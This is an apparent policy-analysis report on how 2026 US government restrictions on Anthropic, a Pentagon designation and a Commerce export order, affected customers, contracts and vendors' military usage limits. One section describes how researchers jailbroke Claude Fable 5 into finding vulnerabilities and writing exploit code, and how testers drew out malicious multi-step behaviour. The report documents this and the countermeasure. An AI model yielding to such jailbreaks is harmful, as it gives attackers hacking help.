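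Other things were also driving Anthropic's growth. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, links it to the programming tool Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, a popular AI agent. Ramp reported that in February, Anthropic was already winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. The dispute may even have brought in some business customers, since OpenAI faced a backlash over its own agreement with the Pentagon.

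Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand, so it was limiting customers' use and turning away revenue, according to Ramp. If a bank paused its purchase in March, Anthropic could have given that computing power to another customer. The bank's decision would still be over-compliance, but Anthropic's total revenue might not have fallen.

The amounts in Smith's statement are small beside that growth. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July, an average increase of about $8 billion a month. The whole $300 million equals little more than one day's growth. Weiss cautions that the figures are extrapolated from a recent period and may include some revenue counted more generously than competitors count theirs. Even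 if the true increase were half as large, Smith's losses could all be real without visibly changing the total.

### Comparing exposed firms with the rest

To measure the effect of the orders, a researcher could compare firms that had Pentagon business to lose with similar firms that had none. In an invented example, 20 percent of each group paid Anthropic in February. By May, the share was 24 percent among contractors and 30 percent among the others. Then

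effect = (24 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −6 percentage points

Anthropic gained customers in both groups, but the orders reduced its share among contractors by 6 points. This is the same difference-in-differences method that Borchert and colleagues used to study exporters. It would need:

1. Each firm's monthly payments to Anthropic in dollars, starting well before February 27, so that smaller contracts are visible as well as cancellations.
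2. Each firm's dependence on the Pentagon before the orders. Public contract records identify prime contractors, but subcontractors are harder to find.
3. Comparison firms of similar size, industry and funding, whose use of Claude had been growing at the same rate. Funding is important because Ramp found that it predicted AI use better than industry did.
4. The same firms' payments to OpenAI, to check whether contractors were cutting their AI budgets in general.
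5. A way to separate Pentagon work from commercial work, since a contractor that removed Claude only from Pentagon work may have been obeying the rule.

The fifth requirement is the hardest because a single invoice may cover both kinds of work. Data by department could help.

Contract renewals are a cleaner test. Many firms had set their renewal dates a year in advance, before anyone knew about the dispute. Those whose contracts came up between February 27 and March 26 had to decide whether to renew while the orders were at their broadest. If they renewed less often than similar firms whose contracts came up in January, the orders are a likely reason, provided that Claude's price and quality had not changed much relative to its competitors'.

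Neither comparison would measure fear that spread to all customers. If retailers also left because of the headlines, the gap between contractors and retailers would understate the total effect.

Nobody appears to have published such a study. Ramp is well placed to attempt one because it has payment data from more than 70,000 American businesses. It can already sort them by state, sector, size and funding, and in November it began to track spending by department. It would still have to match its customers to federal contract records. Anthropic could do the renewal test with its own files, though outsiders would want to check the result.

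The nearest available evidence is Ramp's breakdown by industry for March. Among finance companies, 52 percent paid Anthropic and 46 percent paid OpenAI. Those figures are hard to reconcile with financial firms generally abandoning Claude. But they do not show how the share had changed since February, and a payments startup in Ramp's data may behave differently from the institutions in Smith's statement.

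### How the six forecasts did

The verdicts below are based on the earlier forecasts for the first few months after the designation. "Supported" means the evidence agrees with the forecast but may not rule out other explanations.

| Group | Forecast | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractors | Exit from Pentagon work, then a pause or cut in commercial use | First part supported, second part untested | Lockheed turned to other vendors, while Microsoft kept its non-defense work with Anthropic |
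| Contractors' suppliers | Exit after a customer's questionnaire if they cannot separate military work | Untested | Trade associations reported frozen partnerships but not what prompted them |
| Software companies that build on Claude | Another model for government customers only | Partly supported | One partner switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project |
| Regulated firms | A pause in new purchases while existing use continues | Partly supported | Smith reported disrupted talks with financial institutions |
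| Firms with no federal business | Inquiries, and sometimes a second vendor | Supported overall, but the test of monthly departures is missing | The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose every month from January to June |
| Foreign buyers | Little reaction at first | Untested | Ramp's index covers American businesses |

The evidence doesn't clearly contradict any of the forecasts, partly because there is too little of it to contradict most of them. Microsoft is the best evidence against the forecast for contractors' commercial work, but it has large legal and engineering teams and can separate its defense projects more easily than a small manufacturer can. Lockheed is a poor test because it has so little commercial business.

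Testing the forecast for software companies requires evidence about their other customers. The forecast implies that the partner that switched models for the Food and Drug Administration would keep offering Claude to private hospitals rather than remove it for everyone. Smith's account covers only the government project, so it does not show whether the partner did this.

The evidence on regulated firms fits the pattern, but it comes from Anthropic's own sales chief. Banks often take months to approve software, so some of the disrupted talks might have stalled without any order. The evidence does not cover hospitals. A direct test would compare how many new contracts banks and unregulated firms signed in March and April, relative to the number each had in negotiation in February.

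### After the September 25 ruling

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling provides a second, weaker test of whether firms were reacting more to headlines than to the law. The ruling gave contractors that had been waiting for the court to lift the restriction a reason to make their replacements permanent, but it gave retailers no new legal reason to leave. If firms were reacting more to headlines, some commercial customers should have left as well.

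Customers did not leave in numbers large enough to show in Anthropic's share of businesses. Kharazian reported that this share rose by 1.1 percentage points in October, the first full month after the ruling, while OpenAI's was flat. Anthropic had gained only 1.3 points over the previous three months combined. Its growth had slowed earlier, from 3.8 points in April to 1.4 in June. That slowdown could reflect delayed caution after the April ruling, but more likely Anthropic was running out of easy customers to win because its share was already high.

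Spending was less encouraging for Anthropic. Businesses' spending on its tokens, the units of text AI vendors charge for, rose by 0.5 percent in October, compared with 2.1 percent for OpenAI. Some large customers may have moved work to OpenAI while keeping their Anthropic accounts, a possibility the forecasts had allowed for. But the average price of tokens across the market fell by 21 percent that month, and a few heavy spenders switching to a cheaper model could easily explain the 1.6-point gap.

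Customers may also have negotiated different contract terms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 26 prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. The warning does not establish that any had done so. If a bank did obtain the right to cancel at short notice, it would keep paying unless it used that right, and Ramp would record no change.

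## What happened when the government restricted two models directly?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. American customers lost the models too, although the order did not cover them and they had made no decision about the risk. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic kept rising through the summer, but the available figures do not cover foreign customers.

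### A private letter from the Commerce Secretary

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

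The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, sends these letters privately to tell one company that it now needs a license to export something. The department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

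Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. A 2018 law lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter applied well beyond those countries, requiring a license for foreign nationals everywhere. It covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, because export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

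The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Until then, customers had to rely on a description by Anthropic, which opposed the order.

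### The security concern

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

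The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had called senior officials about the problem. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute had obtained malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, its testers could sometimes make the model carry out several malicious steps in a row. It is unclear whether these findings influenced the Commerce Department.

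Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

If Anthropic's tests are accurate, they largely answer the Amazon report, but they are less reassuring about jailbreaks that someone might find later. Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and Anthropic itself thinks that someone will probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. But a ban on foreign users was poorly suited to this risk, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

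### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order, allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, his letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

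Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The product customers got back was slightly less convenient because the filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding and debugging requests, which Fable 5 passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Was the shutdown over-compliance?

Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving an American customer in Ohio. It stopped doing so to avoid breaking a rule, so this was over-compliance by the definition used for the March cases. The cause was different, however, because Anthropic knew whom the order covered but could not identify those people among its users.

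Suppose a service has a million foreign users and blocks 99 percent of them by checking where they log in. The other 10,000 still get through, and each could be a violation. The check would also miss a Canadian engineer in Seattle who logs in from an American address. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. FedEx similarly could not inspect millions of packages a day, but it kept carrying them and paid a fine.

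A total shutdown was probably the only practical way to comply on the first evening, but that is less certain for the following two weeks. A large American company knows its employees' citizenship and might have been able to limit Fable 5 to those the order allowed. Forrester's *Total Recall* agrees that controlling access is far easier within a workforce than for the public, but adds that Anthropic would also have needed the companies that host or resell its models to enforce the limit. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic tried this. The June 26 exemption did not test such a limit, because it let the partners' foreign employees back in as well.

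The order's legality was also in serious doubt. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give the bureau power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that the bureau lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the Commerce Department's possible defense that access to a model gives away its technology, because someone could ask it huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a process called distillation. The article finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

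If the critics are right, even Anthropic's foreign business was lawful. Calling the shutdown excessive caution would still be harsh, since the company was obeying a direct order under threat of criminal penalties. The same was true of contractors that took Hegseth's post literally in March.

### What customers did next

Many customers probably lost little, because the models were only three days old. Forrester thought most large companies had not yet built them into their products. Anthropic's other models were still available, so a firm could move its work to Opus 4.8 without finding a new vendor. But the British member of Parliament Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research.

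Consultants and lawyers quickly told customers to prepare for another shutdown. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* advised technology chiefs to pay for at least minimal backups. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, including those that automatically switch to the newest version, and to work out which foreign employees could use them. This advice doesn't show how many companies started checking employees' nationality or bought a backup.

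Ramp's payment data show no rush of customers leaving Anthropic. May ended before the order, so that month's figures can't show its effect. The June figures are only partly useful because the index counts firms that cancelled partway through the month, as it did in March.

| Share of American businesses paying | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
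| OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points in July, the first full month after the order, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Its growth had slowed since the spring, but a slower market is a more likely explanation than the shutdown, because OpenAI was hardly growing. The index also wouldn't show if a firm had dropped Fable 5 but kept using an older Claude model.

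In the month after its return, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to the model's price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The price is enough to explain the low figure, but customers might well also have hesitated to build on a model that had already disappeared once.

The evidence is mixed on whether the shutdown led companies to add backup vendors. In Okta's log-in data, the share of companies using a single AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June, but firms had already been adding vendors for months. But Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on a card company's transactions, found that fewer companies were using two vendors a month later. Among software companies and startups that spent meaningful amounts on OpenAI or Anthropic, the share paying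 both fell from 26.8 percent in June to 15.4 percent in July. Perhaps some firms added a second vendor during the shutdown and dropped it when Fable 5 came back. However, the two samples contain different companies, and a few heavy spenders can greatly affect Slash's results.

Anthropic's share of AI spending in the Slash data also rose, from 48 percent in June to 68 percent in July. Total spending more than doubled in the same month, and spending on OpenAI rose too, so the increase may not reflect a recovery from the shutdown. Slash describes its monthly figures as volatile.

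### Reactions abroad

Foreign firms had more reason to worry because they were the order's direct targets. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that Washington could cut off access. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, also cites a survey in which 43 percent of organizations put cost and performance ahead of keeping AI under national control. Warner said most executives he speaks to still think that way. The head of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, saw more concern among decision-makers, but his company stands to gain if Europeans leave American providers.

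European governments objected within days. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step toward normalizing such cut-offs, and proposed ways to make Europe less dependent on foreign services. French politicians urged companies to support Mistral, a Paris-based AI company. But Birchall notes that Mistral's models still trail the leading American ones, so a European firm that switched might have had to accept a weaker product.

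The earlier forecast was that foreign buyers would add a second vendor if they feared losing access. The June order made them fear this, but their statements do not show whether they added one. A fair test would need payment data from European companies for several months before and after June.

### How June differed from March

The March designation reduced Anthropic's business partly by making customers nervous. The June order removed the product, so even customers who weren't nervous had to stop using it.

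| | March designation | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a commercial customer keeps access | The customer | The Commerce Department and Anthropic |
| How fast access ends | When the customer chooses, and within 180 days on Pentagon systems | The same evening |
| Whether a court can intervene in time | Sometimes: an injunction came after 27 days | Unlikely: the order ended before any ruling |
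| What a buyer learns about relying on one vendor | It is risky for firms with Pentagon work | It is risky for everyone, even if the vendor wants to keep serving them |

Few officials had to agree to the June order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to throw out the order. In March, Judge Lin had issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that speed, Legion would have won an injunction on July 10, ten days after Lutnick withdrew the order. Even if Anthropic had sued on June 12, a ruling would have come only a day before the withdrawal. A judge can issue a temporary restraining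 order sooner, but might hesitate to block a national security measure that way. Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

The value of a second vendor depends on how many of the first vendor's models the government shuts down. The retailer in the earlier example gained $200,000 a year from Claude and would have paid $1 million for an emergency replacement. If it could move to Opus 4.8 for $50,000, it would take four shutdowns like June's in a year to cancel out that gain. If an order covered every Claude model, the retailer would again face the $1 million cost, and only a tested alternative from another company would reduce it.

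That alternative may face similar limits. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. Buying from a company outside the United States doesn't remove the problem either, because Forrester points out that such a company has to answer to its own government.

Contracts can cover some of the remaining risk. Spencer Fane points out that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which vendors usually give credits, but may be too short to let a customer cancel. It advises customers to negotiate lower fees and help with switching during a government-ordered suspension, and to require vendors to disclose any export letters they receive. Disclosure would be especially useful because customers can't look up a private letter, whereas contractors can search a public database for supply chain orders. However, Forrester warns that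 the law may forbid vendors from notifying customers.

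## Does a restriction slow the spread of safety-conscious vendors?

The restriction on Anthropic did not visibly slow the spread of its models, since the share of American businesses paying the company rose through the spring and summer of 2026. But the restriction probably made it harder for any AI vendor to keep usage limits in a military contract, an effect that sales figures don't measure.

A safety-conscious vendor can gain customers overall while bans like its own cover less military use. In an invented example, four vendors each supply a quarter of the military's AI, and two of them forbid mass surveillance, so the ban covers half of military use. If the Pentagon excludes one of those two and the other three vendors split its work equally, the ban covers a third. If the remaining vendor then drops its ban to avoid the same treatment, the ban covers no military use, even if the excluded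 vendor signs up thousands of retailers in the same months.

Those retailers would hardly extend the limits' reach, because shops have no use for autonomous weapons. Their revenue makes it easier for the vendor to refuse a Pentagon contract, but a growing vendor may still give up its limits. Anthropic was growing fast when it gave up most of its limits in negotiations with the Pentagon. By January 2026, its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

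### "What Anthropic does, not why"

The September ruling gives vendors the clearest reason to avoid usage limits. The law behind the surviving designation covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, in order to spy through it or to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" what it does. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed, in three steps that CCIA sets out:

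1. To "manipulate" a product means only to skillfully arrange, operate or control it.
2. To "deny" a function means only to decline to grant or allow it.
3. Neither word implies a bad motive or secrecy, so a company that openly builds a model to refuse certain tasks can meet the definition.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas, who wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also quotes his answer to Anthropic's point that the company has no remote "kill switch". He replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

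Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" to cover only subversive acts carried out by deception, and concluded that Congress did not write the law for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". She wrote that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

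Her warning may go somewhat further than the ruling. Katsas relied on more than a contract term, since the D.C. Circuit also cited Claude's trained restrictions and earlier refusals. A company that licenses ordinary translation software and forbids its use in interrogations might be able to argue that its case is different, because its software would translate whatever a soldier typed.

An AI company would find that harder, because trained refusals are a normal part of its product. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, for example, and the majority's definition contains no exception for refusals that almost everyone supports. The rest of the statute protects such a vendor by requiring the head of the agency to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority did not apply that second condition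 strictly, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. A vendor that limits what its product will do therefore depends heavily on the Pentagon choosing not to use its power.

### The "any lawful use" term

The Pentagon began removing vendors' limits before it designated any vendor. In January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The order appears in a Department of War (2026) strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A vendor that signs such a contract can still object to a use it considers illegal, but it cannot forbid a lawful use because it is dangerous or because the vendor thinks it is wrong.

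Civilian agencies' contracts nearly included a similar term. In March the General Services Administration drafted a clause that officials would have had to insert in its contracts for AI capabilities (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026)). According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms.

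The draft would also have affected vendors that sell nothing directly to the government. Baker Botts, a law firm, describes a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the AI vendor behind its tool met every provision, even though it bought model access on standard terms it could not negotiate. Its simplest solution would have been to use a vendor without limits that conflicted with the draft.

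In June, the agency proposed a revised clause that pulled back from the broad license and would give contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government could end a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision was still a proposal on July 20, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. The pressure on limits is thus much stronger in military contracts than in civilian ones.

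### Did the orders chill speech about AI safety?

Limits also spread when people in the industry argue for them in public, so a restriction could slow that spread by making it risky to argue for them. The two courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Henderson did not reach the question, because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

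Lin gave more weight to how the government acted. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without any official calling them a security risk. Hegseth raised the possibility of a designation only after the dispute became public, and he announced the punishment on social media before his department started the formal process. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example is meant to deter others, and she presumed that its audience was "other AI companies and defense contractors".

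Under Katsas's ruling, a vendor may campaign for AI regulation but takes a serious risk if it refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential. Under Lin's, the Pentagon may drop a vendor that refuses, but may not punish it for explaining the refusal in public. A vendor that wants to keep its limits will usually have to both refuse terms and speak publicly, so it cannot easily tell which ruling would protect it.

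Lin also received briefs on the effect on other people. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies wrote that the orders threatened open discussion among those who best understand how the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings. These are predictions by people who opposed the orders, and nobody has counted how many engineers or companies stayed silent. After the September ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

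In the Washington case, 15 groups or individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic and one filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, but they signed "in their personal capacities", and neither company appears by name on the court's list. This is consistent with a mild chilling effect, though a company may also stay out of a rival's lawsuit for ordinary commercial reasons.

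### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI says the agreement allows all lawful uses but rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, the company said it had added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans. It published only extracts of the contract.

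OpenAI says it kept limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, but the companies differ on who decides where those limits lie. Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allows. A term that forbids autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already does so adds little to the law, and it becomes weaker if the Pentagon loosens its policy. The term could still be useful, because breaking the law would also breach the contract and give the vendor its own reason to object.

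OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its technical safeguards. In a memo to his staff that leaked in March, Amodei called this "safety layer" "safety theater". He runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, so he was hardly neutral, but his claim can be tested. If the safeguards never block a lawful request, they enforce nothing beyond the law. If they sometimes do, OpenAI can withhold a lawful use, which is what the Pentagon found unacceptable in Anthropic.

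By the majority's definition, moving a limit from the contract into the software would not make a vendor safer, because a safeguard that stops a model from answering "denies" a function more directly than a contract term does. If OpenAI's safeguards have ever blocked a lawful military request, the Pentagon has tolerated from OpenAI what it called a risk in Anthropic. The difference in treatment could be fair, since government lawyers said their problem with Anthropic was a lack of trust. But a third vendor could learn little from that about which safeguards it may keep.

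Less is known about Google and xAI, which develops Grok. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the Pentagon planned to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks, but does not discuss the terms. Hegseth's January instruction applies to every vendor, so any agreement that Google or xAI has signed since then should contain "any lawful use". Only the contracts could show whether any vendor obtained an exception. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, but he named none of them.

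The designation cannot be the only reason rivals' limits are loose. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Military contracts were attractive enough to prompt both changes long before anyone threatened to call an American AI company a supply chain risk.

### Did the dispute make Claude more popular?

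A restriction can also bring a vendor publicity. Claude rose to the top of the US app download charts in the days after the February 27 posts. Its quality and price could not have changed much over a weekend, so the dispute is the most likely cause.

The new users' motives are less clear. Some probably wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing or to protest OpenAI's agreement. Others may have first heard of Claude because the President had attacked it. A free download also doesn't show that a person would accept a worse or more expensive model to support limits on military AI.

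Businesses buying AI for the first time are a better test because they pay and had no earlier contract to keep. But in Ramp's data, Anthropic was already winning about 70 percent of those that chose between it and OpenAI in February, before the posts could have had much effect. The negotiations had been in the news since January, so Anthropic's reputation might explain part of that figure, but product quality better explains most of it, given the popularity of Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

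Buyers can also mean different things by "safety". A bank may prefer a vendor whose models make fewer mistakes or leak less data, and have no opinion about autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's general reputation for care helps its sales, but the two limits that caused the dispute do not.

Surveys of buyers have not separated these motives. The survey that Birchall cited after the June export order suggests that many buyers won't pay much for a principle, but its questions were about national control over AI, not usage limits. A more useful survey would offer buyers pairs of invented models that differ in price, accuracy and usage limits. Their choices would show how much accuracy, if any, they would give up for a vendor that refuses some military work.

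Parts of the government also kept using Anthropic's models. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying an early version of Mythos in April. The agencies wanted the model enough to work with the company. Anthropic was offering it for defensive cybersecurity, which neither of its two limits forbids, so they didn't have to settle the argument about limits first.

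### Should a military depend on a vendor with limits?

The Pentagon's argument is about planning and accountability, and it does not assume that Anthropic is malicious. A military plans years ahead and builds its tools into larger systems. If a vendor can withhold a lawful use, commanders have to plan for a tool being unavailable when they need it, and they may discover during an operation that it is. Elected leaders, unlike a vendor's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor takes on critical work but reserves control over lawful uses.

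A vendor's limits can also change. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas suggested at the same hearing that the Pentagon could set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the kill switch and still worry that the model was unpredictable. His opinion described a reasonable fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Two sides can sign the same contract in good faith and later disagree about what it permits. Michael claimed that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception. If that is accurate, it is a serious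 weakness in a weapon or an intelligence system.

A commercial buyer can reasonably think the same way. A security company that tests its clients' networks may find that a vendor's cyber safeguards block legitimate work. If it buys another model for that reason, it is choosing a product that suits it better, not over-complying. A safety-conscious vendor will always lose some business this way.

This argument fully justifies the Pentagon in buying from another vendor, but it is a much weaker justification for the rest of what the government did. A contractor's marketing department can use Claude without making any weapon less reliable. Even inside the Pentagon, a limit that a vendor states before signing is easier to plan around than one that appears later, and the Pentagon had worked under these two limits for more than a year. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities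 "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not describe its models as unsafe or insecure.

A contract could also address the fear of new limits. The vendor could promise to leave each approved version in place for two years and to give a year's notice of any new restriction. Anthropic could easily keep this promise because it cannot change a model after delivery. The promise would not fully satisfy Katsas, because a two-year-old model may be badly out of date, but it would give the Pentagon time to move to another vendor.

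Removing the limits on use does not remove the risk of a refusal either. Every large AI company trains its models to decline some requests, and nobody can predict perfectly which ones. An "any lawful use" term gives the Pentagon a legal right to an answer but does not ensure that the model will produce one. The Pentagon therefore needs testing and a second vendor, whatever its contract terms.

### What a new vendor would decide

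Imagine a young AI company that is deciding whether to forbid mass surveillance in all its contracts. It should adopt the limit if

customers gained > Pentagon work lost + (chance of designation × other business lost)

with each amount in yearly profit. Suppose the limit would attract commercial customers worth $3 million and cost the company $2 million of Pentagon work. If it sells to the military with the limit in place, it sees a 5 percent chance of a designation.

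Restrictions would slow the spread of limits if a designation frightened away many other customers. If a designation would cost the company $40 million, a 5% chance of one creates an expected loss of $2 million. Adding the limit's other costs of $2 million brings the total to $4 million, and the company drops the limit. Restrictions would not slow the spread if commercial customers mostly ignored a designation, as Anthropic's did. If a designation would cost only $4 million, the expected loss is $200,000, the total is $2.2 million, and the company keeps the limit.

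The company could also stay out of military work altogether. It would still give up the $2 million, but its chance of a designation would fall close to zero, so keeping the limit would be worthwhile under either assumption. Some risk would remain, because a contractor could build the company's model into a product it sells to the Pentagon.

| | If restrictions slow the spread of limits | If they do not |
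|---|---|---|
| New vendors that want military work | Accept "any lawful use" from the start | Some announce limits and accept the loss of Pentagon contracts |
| New vendors with no interest in military work | Keep limits but say little about them | Advertise their limits to customers |
| Rivals' commercial terms | Stay the same or become looser | Become stricter as rivals compete for the same customers |
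| Limits in Pentagon contracts | Only those already in the law | Only those already in the law |

The last row is the same in both columns because the Pentagon's contract term, if officials apply it as written, excludes any vendor that insists on limits beyond those the law requires. Commercial success can offset the revenue a vendor loses by refusing the term, but it doesn't add that vendor's limits to the Pentagon's contracts with other vendors.

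Once a dispute has begun, a vendor may also be too late to avoid a restriction by giving way. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting his terms. But the government later told Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract, which she took as a concession that accepting on February 27 would not have prevented the designation. A new vendor that accepts her reading has reason to choose between adopting no limits and not bidding before it first talks to the Pentagon.

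A small company would also be more vulnerable than Anthropic was. Anthropic had a product that customers badly wanted and enough money to sue in two courts at once, and it still waited 27 days for its first injunction. A startup with six months of cash and three large customers might lose one of those customers in that time, and its investors would probably advise it not to take the risk.

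## How much leverage does the government gain from firms it does not regulate?

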